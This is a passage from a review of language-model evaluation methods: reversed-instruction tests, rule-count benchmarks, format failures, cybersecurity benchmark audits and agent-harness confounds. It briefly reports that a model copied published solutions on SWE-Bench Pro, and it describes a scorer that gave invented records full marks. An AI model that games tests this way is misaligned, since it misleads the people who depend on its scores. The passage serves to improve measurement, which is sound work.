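In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), Qwen3.5-122B usually wrote the answer without the box when asked for a direct answer inside one. Strict scoring could not parse these replies, so the researchers graded the larger models on content instead. In another condition, 20.0% of the replies from DeepSeek V4.1-Flash had a box with no answer in it.

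### Telling a model not to give the standard answer

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave models the same items with two instructions. The standard instruction was to give the correct answer. The other was to give a wrong option on multiple-choice questions, the opposite label for a text's sentiment (positive or negative), or twice the answer to a math problem. A model that ignored this second instruction would give the standard answer, which an ordinary scorer would mark correct.

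The simplest measure of disobedience is how often a model gives the standard answer after being told not to. But a model that cannot solve the items will seldom give the standard answer under any instruction, so it will look obedient. Farajidizaji and Raina therefore count only the items that the model solved under the standard instruction. Their conditional failure rate is

Failure rate = items with the standard answer under both instructions / items with the standard answer under the standard instruction

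Suppose models E and F each answer 100 multiple-choice questions. Under the standard instruction, E gets 90 right and F gets 40. When told to choose a wrong option, each still chooses the right one on 36 questions, all of which it had answered correctly before. The simple measure divides by all 100 questions, so it is 36% for both models. The conditional failure rate divides by only the questions the model had answered correctly, so it is 36/90 = 40% for E and 36/40 = 90% for F. F rarely follows the instruction on questions it can answer, but the simple measure doesn't show this because F can answer so few.

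The study tested five Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. In each cell of the table, the first number is accuracy under the standard instruction and the second is the conditional failure rate, both averaged over three wordings of the instructions.

| Model size | Reading questions (RACE-Middle) | Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | Math problems (MAWPS) | Math problems (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
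| 0.8 billion | 70.2%, 95.7% | 82.5%, 93.6% | 27.0%, 60.8% | 8.7%, 60.7% |
| 2 billion | 81.1%, 98.0% | 84.6%, 84.1% | 39.8%, 24.2% | 5.9%, 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 90.6%, 80.7% | 89.1%, 36.8% | 71.3%, 25.2% | 48.3%, 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 92.8%, 25.1% | 90.4%, 49.9% | 80.7%, 4.2% | 78.3%, 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 95.0%, 4.2% | 92.0%, 8.6% | 93.6%, 5.6% | 97.0%, 17.7% |

The film reviews are the clearest example. Accuracy rises by less than 10 points from the smallest model to the largest, while the failure rate falls from 93.6% to 8.6%. Judged by accuracy alone, the five models would look much alike. Larger models did not always follow instructions better, though. On MultiArith, the 27-billion-parameter model solved the most problems but returned the undoubled answer more than three times as often as the 9-billion-parameter model.

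Farajidizaji and Raina's statement that the small models' failure rates approach 100% is true of reading and sentiment but not of math, where the 2-billion-parameter model's rate was below 25%. That low rate doesn't show that the model doubled its answers, because any number other than the original answer counts as a departure from it. On MultiArith, the rate is also based on only about 11 items (5.9% of 180 problems).

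Guessing also affects the measure. A model that responded to the reversed instruction by picking one of four options at random would have a failure rate of 25%, about the same as the 9-billion-parameter model's rate on the reading questions. The sentiment task has only two labels, so any label other than the standard answer is the requested one.

The wording of the instruction mattered a great deal for the middle-sized models. On a set of financial sentences, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 57.3% across three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47.5 points. That spread is possible only if the model almost always followed the instruction under one wording and failed on more than 80% of solved items, on average, under the other two. A test with a single wording could therefore have shown the model almost always following the instruction or usually failing to.

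The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning mode, and for multiple-choice and sentiment tasks they read the answer from the first token, so a model had to work out the right answer and reverse it in one step. Some of the failures to follow the instruction may come from an inability to do both at once. Letting the models write down the correct answer first would test this.

### Adding more instructions

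Instructions to give the wrong answer are unusual in ordinary prompts, which more often contain a list of compatible rules, as in the two tests by Harada and colleagues described earlier. ManyIFEval adds one to ten rules to 216 writing tasks, and StyleMBPP adds one to six style rules to 500 programming problems. Because the tasks stay the same, a falling score reflects the added rules. The table gives the percentage of replies that followed every rule in the prompt.

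| Model | Writing, 1 rule | Writing, 5 rules | Writing, 10 rules | Code, 1 rule | Code, 3 rules | Code, 6 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95 | 72 | 48 | 96 | 67 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 57 | 21 | 93 | 76 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95 | 40 | 2 | 86 | 39 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96 | 63 | 19 | 92 | 56 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95 | 71 | 38 | 90 | 66 | 12 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100 | 90 | 78 | 95 | 79 | 37 |

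These models are now old, but the comparison between them still matters for benchmark design. Their scores are within 6 points of each other with one writing rule, but range from 2% to 78% with ten. Older benchmarks did not show such differences. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B score within about 2 points of each other on IFEval, a widely used instruction-following test with at most three rules per prompt, and within about 3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. With six code rules, GPT-4o scores 68%, DeepSeek-V3 1% and Qwen2.5-72B 11%.

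GPT-4o's results illustrate the interference between rules described earlier. It followed a single writing rule 94% of the time. At that rate, it would follow ten independent rules together 0.94¹⁰ = 54% of the time, but it followed all ten only 21% of the time. Its average success rate on each rule in the ten-rule prompts was 85%, and 0.85¹⁰ is 20%, close to the observed 21%.

An average can mislead even when it comes from the right prompts. Given six code rules, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed each rule 80% of the time on average, which predicts that it would follow all six 26% of the time (0.80⁶). It did so only 1% of the time, because it almost never kept to the limit on line length in these prompts. Predictions from each rule's own rate, instead of an average, were off by only 1 point. The long lines may have come from a license notice that another rule requires. If so, the failures were caused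 by a clash between those two rules, not by the number of rules.

Reasoning improved instruction following. OpenAI's o3-mini followed all ten writing rules 53% of the time at low reasoning effort and 78% at high effort, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did twice as well as DeepSeek-V3. In its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 goes through the rules one by one before drafting. The *f* in the product model therefore depends on the model's ability to plan and check its work, which many benchmarks would count as reasoning.

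### Which rules, and where in the list

Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, tested seven models with rules closer to those a business might set. Each of the 4,000 prompts in their benchmark, MOSAIC, asks for a marketing email, product review, help-page entry or internal memo and includes 1 to 20 rules from a pool of 21. MOSAIC scores only whether the response follows those rules.

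Success depended heavily on the rule. All seven models kept sentences under 25 words at least 99% of the time. None hit a target range on a readability formula more than 81% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 8B hit it 42% of the time. The models differed most on a rule to organize the text into lists using only dashes. Llama 3.3 70B followed it 99% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 66%, Qwen3 8B 34% and DeepSeek-R1 8B 7%.

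Purpura and colleagues read this spread as a weakness of particular models, but it may partly reflect how the models chose between conflicting rules. The pool also contains a rule to write the body in two or three paragraphs, which is hard to combine with lists. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, the worst at lists, followed the paragraph rule 95% and 99% of the time, while the two Llama models, the best at lists, followed it only 76% and 81% of the time. Testing the list rule alone would show how far DeepSeek-R1's 7% reflects a real inability.

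The researchers found other clashes between instructions. For nearly all the models, replies that used the required keywords tended to miss the readability target, perhaps because the keywords were long. Qwen3 had trouble producing JSON when it also had to begin the text with a special marker. Putting a marker before the JSON makes the output invalid, so success may depend on where the scorer looks for the marker.

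The order of the rules also mattered. The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed rules near the start of the list more reliably, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude did better on later ones. Position is partly confounded with list length, because only prompts with 20 rules have a rule in 20th place. If long lists are harder, later positions will look worse even if position has no effect. That could explain some of the advantage of early rules, but not why three models did better on later ones.

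Some near-perfect scores in MOSAIC may be partly due to the grading. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored how well replies followed rules about meaning, such as having a clear purpose or avoiding contradictions, on a scale from 1 to 10, and about half marks counted as a success. Its judgments matched those of two human experts 82% and 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 94% of the time. Harada and colleagues found a much larger problem when they used GPT-4o to judge rules that a program can check. For prompts with ten rules, GPT-4o judged that 66% of replies followed them all, compared with 21% according to the program.

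### Passing the format check with a poor answer

IFEval checks its rules with programs, which avoids lenient judges but ignores the content of the reply. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) describes an item that asks for a story from a man's perspective, with some conversation and at most two uses of the letter "i". The scorer counts only the letter, so a reply consisting of any single letter passes.

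Zhou and Shbita then scored a dummy model that replies "AAA" to every prompt. It got 17.55, and GPT-2 got 19.72. The constant reply satisfies instructions to leave something out or keep it short, but fails those that require particular content.

This shows that IFEval's floor is well above zero, much as guessing sets a floor on a multiple-choice test, but it is weaker evidence about high scores. GPT-2 barely beats a constant reply, which is unsurprising for a 2019 model that was not trained to follow instructions. If 17.55 is the floor, GPT-4o's score of 84.3 is about 81% of the way from the floor to 100. The larger danger is reading a score of 84 as a measure of how good the replies are, because a dull or incoherent story can get the same score as a good one.

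IFEval scores may not measure how well a model follows rules in general. Zhou and Shbita cite work in which reordering or rephrasing the instructions lowered scores by up to 61.8%, and they note that developers train models on examples built like IFEval's.

Adding a judge for content does not always reveal why a reply failed. One prompt in another benchmark, ComplexBench, tells the model to discuss ancient Chinese classics at length but to answer questions about any other books with a stock sentence saying it is still learning. The user then asks about four famous Chinese novels. If the model replies with the stock sentence, it may not have known that the novels are classics, or it may have misapplied the instruction. Zhou and Shbita point out that the scoring questions cannot distinguish these two causes.

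### Instructions in long tasks

Long tasks put more text between an instruction and the point where the model must act on it. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) adapted 15 office tasks in which an agent uses email, calendars, spreadsheets and databases. It kept each task's prompt the same and increased the information in these sources from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. The share of runs that Claude Opus 4.5 completed fell from 96.0% to 14.7%, and GPT-5.2's share fell from 72.0% to 21.3%.

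A script compares the final state of the files with the correct one and scores it one or zero, so the scores do not show which failures came from missed instructions. Zeng and colleagues read the transcripts and identified four problems: weaker instruction following, weaker reasoning, stopping the search too early and altering facts the agent had already found. They give examples of these problems but do not count how often they occur.

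Their example of a missed instruction shows why such failures would be hard to count. The prompt told the agent to record its results in an existing file, `record.csv`, keeping its format and column names. The agent never opened the file, and it wrote the results under different column names. That broke an explicit rule, but the agent could not have known the right names without looking, so the failure could equally be a case of too little exploration.

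The set-up may also have removed some instructions. When the text exceeded a model's limit, the researchers kept only the most recent part. Unless they exempted the original prompt, the model could no longer see its rules. Claude Opus 4.5's runs at the 128,000-token level averaged 433,000 tokens, more than twice its limit of 200,000. GPT-5.2's runs at that level averaged 141,000 tokens, well within its limit of 400,000, but it still scored only 38.7%, so losing text is unlikely to explain most of its decline.

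*LongGenbench* (Wu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models follow instructions while writing long outputs. One task is to describe a 100-floor skyscraper floor by floor. The prompt sets rules for single floors (a gym on the 34th), ranges (a shopping mall on floors 1 to 9) and intervals (a small garden on every tenth floor from the 20th). The models, all from 2024 or earlier, did best on the single-floor rules and worst on the interval rules, and they followed the rules less often once the output passed about 4,000 tokens.

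The researchers measured the share of instructions the model followed, both among those whose section it wrote and among all instructions. The table gives results for outputs of about 16,000 tokens.

| Model | Sections written | Followed, out of those with a section | Followed, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.0% | 34.8% | 33.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.2% | 42.9% | 24.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.3% | 34.4% | 29.2% |
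| Phi-3.5-8x7B | 26.9% | 46.4% | 11.3% |

GPT-4o scores higher than GPT-4o-mini on the sections it wrote but lower overall, because it often gave a few sample sections instead of the whole document. Phi-3.5 scores highest on the sections it wrote and lowest overall. Part of its lead on written sections probably comes from stopping early, since all the models follow instructions best in early sections.

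The conditional failure rate has the same weakness. It counts only the items a model solves, and a weak model solves mostly easy ones, so two models' rates can come from quite different sets of items. A tester could avoid this by comparing the models only on items that both solve.

Wu and colleagues also compared these scores with scores on RULER, the set of artificial long-input tests. The correlation was 0.51 at 16,000 tokens and 0.66 at 32,000, which they interpret as a partial overlap between the abilities to read and write long texts. Their chart shows only five models, so a correlation of 0.66 is compatible with anything from a moderately negative relationship to a nearly perfect positive one.

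### How often the format alone fails

Most benchmarks report scores after their software has cleaned up the models' replies, so readers cannot see how many replies failed before cleanup. Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026), in *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, report both the scores after cleanup and the failures before it. They asked five models to extract facts such as sample sizes, variables and effect sizes from 52 scientific articles and return them as JSON under a specified key. The models either received all the articles on a subject at once or processed them one at a time and then combined the results. The table gives the share of outputs that failed the format check before any repair.

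| Model | All articles at once | One article at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 5.4% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 (229B) | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3.5 (122B) | 10.3% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 16.9% | 65.4% |

The two columns count different kinds of error. When the Qwen models processed one article at a time, nearly all their errors were wrong keys, such as "result" where the prompt asked for "answers". When they received all the articles at once, nearly all their errors were empty lists under the right key. A program can read an empty list, and the list may be empty because the model found nothing, so these errors could equally be counted as retrieval failures. With empty lists left out, the larger Qwen model made one format error in 390 outputs when it received all the articles at once.

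Wrong keys had little to do with extraction quality. After repair, the larger Qwen model scored 49.1 at pairing each study population with its sample size when working one article at a time, the best of the five models. GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 tied for second with 36.4. If a scorer had rejected the 41.5% of Qwen's outputs that had format errors, and those errors were spread evenly over the questions, Qwen would have scored about 29, below both. Gemma 4 never broke the format in either condition, but it was not the best at extraction overall.

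Format errors can also create a gap in scores between groups of questions. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025) compared open models' scores in English and Bengali. With exact matching, Qwen2.5-72B scored 29.5 points lower in Bengali than in English. When a judging model scored the content instead, the gap was 8.9 points. Qwen2.5-72B broke the required format in 24.7% of its Bengali replies and 0.9% of its English ones, so most of its apparent weakness in Bengali came from formatting errors.

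### Whether weaker models lose more

If every model lost the same share of its marks to format rules, the ranking would not change. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) gave an early reason to doubt that the losses are equal. Auxiliary task demands are difficulties in a test that are unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. The idea comes from developmental psychology, where a child may fail a reasoning test because she did not understand the question or could not hold back a first response.

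Hu and Frank compared versions of a test with heavier and lighter demands. To test grammar, they gave a model "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the demanding version, they asked the model which sentence was more grammatical and told it to reply 1 or 2. In the lighter version, they checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. In another comparison, models had to produce an answer to a reasoning problem in the demanding version and choose between given answers in the lighter one. Scores were higher with lighter demands, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters or less training. A demanding test can therefore exaggerate how far a small model is behind a larger one.

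Guessing may explain part of the gap between choosing an answer and producing one. One set of reasoning problems offered the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, so a model that guessed at random could be right about half the time when choosing but almost never when producing its own answer. The grammar comparison avoids this problem because both versions have two options.

*Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) shows that correcting for guessing can reverse which benchmark has the larger loss. In experiments by Du and colleagues on long inputs, Mistral lost 34.2 points on GSM8K, where it had to produce an answer, and 20.3 on MMLU, where it chose from four options. But it lost 70% of its MMLU score above the 25% that guessing would earn, compared with 48% of its GSM8K score. The same study weakened eight models by compressing them or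 adding random changes. After a correction for chance, performance on multiple-choice questions held up better than performance on questions requiring a short written answer in five of the eight models, fewer than the seven the researchers had required. They recommend comparing scores only within one answer format and reporting failures to follow the template separately from wrong answers.

Later tests only partly support the idea that format constraints hurt weaker models more. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 scored 89.3% and 88.7% on hard math problems, but their results diverged widely once the prompt added format constraints. Since the two were almost equally good at the task, this is consistent with a penalty for smaller models but not with one for models that are worse at the task. The paper defines capability by the score on these problems,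 but it classes GPT-4o, which scored lowest (56.2%), as strong and Haiku as weak.

Training can matter more than size. In *Script Fragmentation and Format*, exact matching most heavily penalized models trained to reason, because they wrote out their reasoning first, which broke a rule about how the answer must begin.

A simpler answer format can also distort scores. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) first reported that additional training had lowered models' commonsense scores by 3.0 points, a loss that appeared in all 12 trained versions. When the researchers asked the same 300 questions but allowed only a letter as the answer, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points, and they withdrew the claim. On logic questions, however, the letter-only format left the original model no room to reason, and its score fell to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

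*Models Know Models Best* (2026) also found that the better format depends on the task. On tests that ask for the natural continuation of a passage, models did poorly when they had to name the letter of an option and better when the researchers scored the text of each option. Worked examples in the prompt helped most in whichever format suited the task less, which suggests part of the difficulty was understanding what the format required.

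### When other software reads the answer

Scorers should not always ignore format. Purpura and colleagues at the bank Capital One point out that companies increasingly use models as components whose output goes to other programs. A program that looks for "answers" and finds "result" may stop or record nothing, even if the extraction is accurate. For a company that plans to connect a model to such a program, following the format is part of the task, and Qwen's 41.5% is a real failure rate.

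The harm a format error does depends on what the surrounding software can repair. Tan and colleagues recovered misformatted outputs before scoring them, and a company could often do the same by having its program accept several names for a key. The renamed columns in `record.csv` might be harder to fix if other programs had already used the file. A benchmark that represents a particular product should therefore apply exactly the repairs that the product applies.

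For their programming problems, Harada and colleagues report separately whether the code works, whether it follows every style rule, and whether it does both. A prospective user can choose the result that fits their needs. The extra results take very little extra work, because a tester can rescore saved replies without rerunning the model.

Rescoring the replies more leniently does not undo the format rule's effect on the answer itself. A model that had to reply with a single letter, for example, answered without writing out its reasoning. To measure that effect, the tester has to run the model again without the rule.

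## Audits of scoring rules and agent software

A benchmark audit keeps the questions the same and changes the evaluator's choices, such as the limit on reply length, the code that reads the answer, or the harness. Most of the experiments so far instead changed what the model received or had to do. The two main audit methods are again rescoring saved replies and rerunning the model. If the score changes a lot with the evaluator's choices, it is weak evidence about the model alone.

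Berriche and colleagues call the two methods re-scoring and re-generation. Re-scoring isolates the effect of a choice exactly, because the model's replies are identical in both versions. On RedSage-Bench, one of the cybersecurity benchmarks they audited, the model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its whole reply had to match the correct letter and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. The matching rule accounts for the whole gap, because the model often gave the right letter and then kept writing. A choice that takes effect before the model replies, such as the wording of the prompt, requires re-generation, so the comparison also includes any chance variation between runs.

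### Eight cybersecurity benchmarks

The audit covered 48,662 questions in 23 tasks from eight benchmarks. The ten models were two commercial models, four general open models and four open models trained for cybersecurity. The researchers compared each benchmark's documentation with its released code and looked for "failure modes", recurring features of the procedure that can change a score even when the model's ability does not change. They identified 15 failure modes and found at least two in every benchmark.

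RedSage-Bench's code stops a model at its first newline. That suits a model that replies with a letter and then explains itself on a new line. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, and the reasoning contains a newline before any answer, so the code stopped it there and passed on an empty reply. The extraction code found no letter, and the scorer marked the question wrong. This happened in all five of the benchmark's tasks, and Qwen3.6 scored 0.0%.

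To fix this, the researchers let the model finish its reply, raised the length limit from 100 tokens to 2,048, and removed the reasoning before looking for the answer. The score rose to 85.9%, close to Llama-3.3's 85.1%. In one example, they state that only the newline rule differed between the two runs, but their recorded settings show that the length limit changed too. With a 100-token limit, many replies would probably have ended mid-reasoning, so removing the newline rule alone might have recovered much less. The 85.9 points are better attributed to changing several settings designed for models that answer immediately.

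SecEval, another of the benchmarks, limited replies to five tokens. The service that ran GPT-5.4 accepts no limit below 16, so it rejected all 2,189 requests. The benchmark's code saved the error messages as if they were replies and searched them for the letters A to D. In a few cases the letter it found happened to match the right answer, which gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

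Each of these failures affected one model in ten, so the largest effects are not representative. The table gives the largest and typical effects in percentage points.

| Evaluator's choice | Method | Largest change | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newline rule and short length limit (RedSage-Bench) | New replies | 85.9 | One model affected |
| Five-token limit (SecEval) | New replies | 81.1 | One model affected |
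| Random sampling or always the likeliest token (CyberMetric) | New replies | 40.0 | 1.9 |
| Three styles of prompt (AthenaBench) | New replies | 40 | 7 |
| Whole reply or only its beginning must match (RedSage-Bench) | Re-scoring | 79.7 | 1.3 |
| Unreadable answers left out or given the worst mark (AthenaBench) | Re-scoring | 85.4 | 55.9 |
| Credit for naming a related attacker (CTI-Bench) | Re-scoring | 30.0 | 14.0 |

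The medians for sampling and for related attackers come from the paper's results for individual models. For attackers, the paper's summary gives a maximum of 70 points and a median of 33.5. But those figures compare lenient scoring on CTI-Bench with strict scoring on AthenaBench, so they also include any difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions. The table's figures come from applying both rules to the same CTI-Bench replies.

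Most of these choices barely change the typical model's score but greatly lower the scores of a few. For example, requiring the whole reply to match lowers the scores of six of the ten models by less than 2 points and those of the other four by between 24 and 80. The small median effect also depends on which rules the auditor compares. RedSage-Bench has a third matching rule, which searches the reply for an answer letter. Across the three rules, the median gap between each model's best and worst score is about 13 points.

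The treatment of unreadable answers is an exception, since it changes most models' scores substantially. In a CTI-Bench task on the causes of software vulnerabilities, only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 replies contained an answer the scoring code could read, and both were correct. The benchmark leaves unreadable replies out of the average, so Gemma-4 scored 100%. Counting them as wrong would lower its score to 0.2%.

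Some of the stored answers were also wrong. Berriche and colleagues flagged questions where at least half the models agreed on an answer that differed from the stored one. An automated check of 998 flagged questions against authoritative sources found 238 errors. One question asks for the length of a data packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of content, and its stored answer is 60 bytes instead of 52. The 23.8% error rate applies only to flagged questions, which are much more likely than others to contain errors.

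### Rankings under common settings

Berriche and colleagues then ran all ten models in a common harness that standardized prompts, limits and scoring as far as each benchmark allowed. Nine moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. The correlation between the old and new rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, ranged from 0.73 on CyberMetric to −0.47 on a set of 100 computer-security questions from MMLU.

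GPT-5.4 is the exception only because the comparison starts from its repaired SecEval score. If the comparison had started from the 0.3% that the released settings produced, GPT-5.4 would have risen from last place to first. The comparison likewise treats Qwen3.6's 85.9% on RedSage-Bench as its original score. Starting from the scores under the released settings would therefore have produced larger shifts than the paper reports.

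On the MMLU questions, Primus-Nemotron, a cybersecurity model, fell from first place with 87% in the original evaluation to eighth with 76% in the common harness. The other three cybersecurity models also fell by three to six places. Repairing unreadable replies should raise a score, so something else must have lowered Primus-Nemotron's. One possibility is the prompt, since the original evaluation uses plain text and the common harness uses each model's chat format. A buyer looking for a specialized model could reach opposite conclusions from the two evaluations.

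The researchers don't claim that their settings are the only correct ones. Whether a related attacker deserves partial credit, for instance, depends on what the benchmark's creators intended. In their common harness, GPT-5.4 graded the replies, including its own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded the other nine models' replies on all but one task and matched 99.6% of the verdicts, so favoritism by the judge probably had little effect.

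New scoring rules explain at most part of the reordering. On AthenaBench, new prompts and generation settings changed the ranking greatly (a correlation of 0.34 with the old one) even when the researchers read the answers in the same way, while switching to the AI judge changed almost nothing (0.99). On SECURE, the new scoring mattered more. The large shifts persisted under repeated resampling of the questions, but the researchers did not measure how much a model's scores vary when it answers the same questions again.

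### A harness that did the model's work

In ComtradeBench, a test of AI agents, the harness produced the answer instead of the model, unlike in the benchmarks above. The agent is supposed to fetch every page of trade records from a simulated data service, retry requests that fail, remove duplicate records and rows of totals, and submit the cleaned records.

In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited this benchmark, which some of them had helped create. On its published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The harness performed every difficult step, leaving little for the models to do.

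A separate defect was that the scorer graded the form of the submission. For correctness, it checked whether the number of records matched the number the agent reported, and for robustness, it gave credit for logging a retry. When the researchers tested it on three prepared submissions, correct records scored 0.987 out of 1, invented records with a consistent report also scored 0.987, and an empty file with a tidy report scored 0.648.

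To separate the two defects, the researchers ran seven models on one task with the original harness and with a slim one that left every step to the model. They graded each submission with both the original scorer and a new one that compared the records with the correct ones. The new scorer uses F1, which combines precision (the share of submitted records that are correct) with recall (the share of correct records that the agent submitted):

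F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Each figure in the table is an average of five runs.

| Model | Original harness, form graded | Slim harness, form graded | Original harness, records graded | Slim harness, records graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.987 | 0.902 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.987 | 0.948 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.987 | 0.768 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
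| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 | 0.781 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.987 | 0.614 | 1.000 | 0.400 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.987 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.987 | 0.523 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Replacing only the scorer leaves all the models tied at 1.000. The new scorer is accurate, but its scores reflect the harness, because the harness submitted identical records regardless of which model it used.

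Replacing the harness while keeping the original scorer separates the models' scores, but some of the differences do not reflect whether the submitted records were correct. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 both submitted perfect records, yet their scores differed by 0.180. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4o was smaller, at 0.154, even though GPT-4o often submitted nothing useful. Llama scored 0.523 without submitting any correct records.

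Only the last column reflects both what the models did and whether it was right. Four models tie in that column because the task is too easy for them. A larger test used the slim harness and the new scorer on five tasks, with ten runs of each. Fable 5 averaged 0.974, GPT-5 0.930 and Haiku 4.5 0.924. GPT-5 was less reliable than Haiku despite its slightly higher average. Its worst run scored zero, while Haiku's worst scored 0.787.

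### When a score can support a claim about the model

From this case, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues derive a condition for reading a benchmark score as a measure of a model's capability. The harness must leave to the model every decision that the benchmark's creators claim it tests. In symbols, D_claimed ⊆ D_model, where D_claimed is the set of those decisions and D_model is the set the model makes. A benchmark presented as a test of error recovery fails this condition if its harness retries every failed request. Its creators can either let the model handle the errors or describe the score as the performance of the whole system.

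The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the scorer must also reward correct work and the model's decisions must be able to affect the result. In an intermediate version of ComtradeBench, the model's only relevant decision was whether to retry a failed request or skip the page. The models never skipped a page in 120 runs, so the decision could not distinguish between them.

Giving the model more to do can also add a confound. With the slim harness, the model has to write out every cleaned record again to submit it. Llama fetched about 83% of the records in the intermediate version but submitted an empty file in the slim one, and Qwen2.5-7B never made a valid submission. The researchers therefore caution that these zero scores reflect a failure to resend data rather than poor decisions about faults.

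One task had 750 records, too many for a model to resend in full. At about 54 tokens per record, the full set would need about 40,500 tokens, but the limit was 6,000 for most models and 12,000 for reasoning models. A model with the lower limit could resend only about 15% of the records, so its F1 could not exceed about 0.26 even if it made no mistakes. The researchers left this task out of their results.

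GPT-4o's zeros have yet another cause. In each of 30 runs of the duplicates task, it first requested page 0, although the pages start at 1. In 14 runs it eventually tried page 1 and then removed the duplicates perfectly. In the other 16 it kept repeating the same request and finally submitted no records. The task was supposed to test removing duplicates, but GPT-4o's score depended entirely on whether it recovered from the page error. The service contributed to these failures because its error message marked the request as worth retrying.

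ComtradeBench is an extreme case. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues also classified the scorers of eight other benchmarks and found none that mainly graded form. Six grade the outcome, one checks whether the model's output matches a specification, and one uses an AI judge with no correct answer to compare against. The researchers ran four of the nine scorers, including ComtradeBench's, and classified the rest from their code.

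τ-bench, an outcome-graded benchmark, tests agents on customer-service requests. Its scorer correctly rejected a run with one wrong database entry. But 5 of its 115 retail tasks require no action, so an agent that does nothing passes them. The benchmark also has four harnesses, and switching between them lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.667 to 0.400 on 15 tasks. That is a drop of only four tasks, and rerunning Sonnet 4.6 with no changes moved its score by two tasks.

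### One model, several harnesses

Much larger studies and leaderboards of coding agents also report big differences between harnesses. In SWE-bench and its successor, SWE-bench Pro, an agent must fix problems in real software projects, and hidden tests grade the fix. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 4.9-point gap between the highest and lowest of the six leading models in SEAL.

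Zhang, Xu and colleagues took those numbers from a leaderboard page published by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. The comparison also predates *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, many because the tests required something missing from the instructions or because the grading software was faulty. Dan, Da and colleagues also cut off internet access after finding that a model had copied published solutions. If SEAL and Claude Code gave models different internet access, that could account for some of the 9.5 points.

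The gaps are still larger on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs the same models in several harnesses. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a small subset of SWE-bench tasks in SWE-Agent, a harness designed for coding, and 34% in the project's general-purpose harness. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's fell by nearly 48 points. These figures are also second-hand, and because they compare a specialized harness with a general one, they are a poor guide to the difference between two good coding harnesses.

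In *Position* (2026), Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues at the coding-tools company Tessl compare leaderboard entries for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks performed through a computer's command line. The scores range from 58.0% in the Claude Code harness to 79.8% in the ForgeCode harness. Different teams submitted the entries and may have used different settings for how long the model reasons. Teams also have an incentive to tune their harnesses to the tasks on a public leaderboard.

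Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran a more controlled test on 100 SWE-bench tasks, using three models and their own three harnesses. The first harness could not recover from errors or shorten a long history. The second could do both, and the third also checked the model's work. Each percentage is the average of two runs.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
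| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The researchers calculate that the variance in scores between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. But they deliberately chose models with similar scores and harnesses with different features, so the ratio reflects that choice as much as it reflects agents in general, and they don't claim it is universal. They also count six cases in which two models swapped ranks between harnesses. Two of these depend on Kimi's half-point lead over GPT-5.4 in the middle column, which is one solved task in 200 attempts. The gain of 8.5 to 13 points from the minimal to the full harness is firmer evidence that the harness affects scores.

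### Comparing a new harness with a rerun

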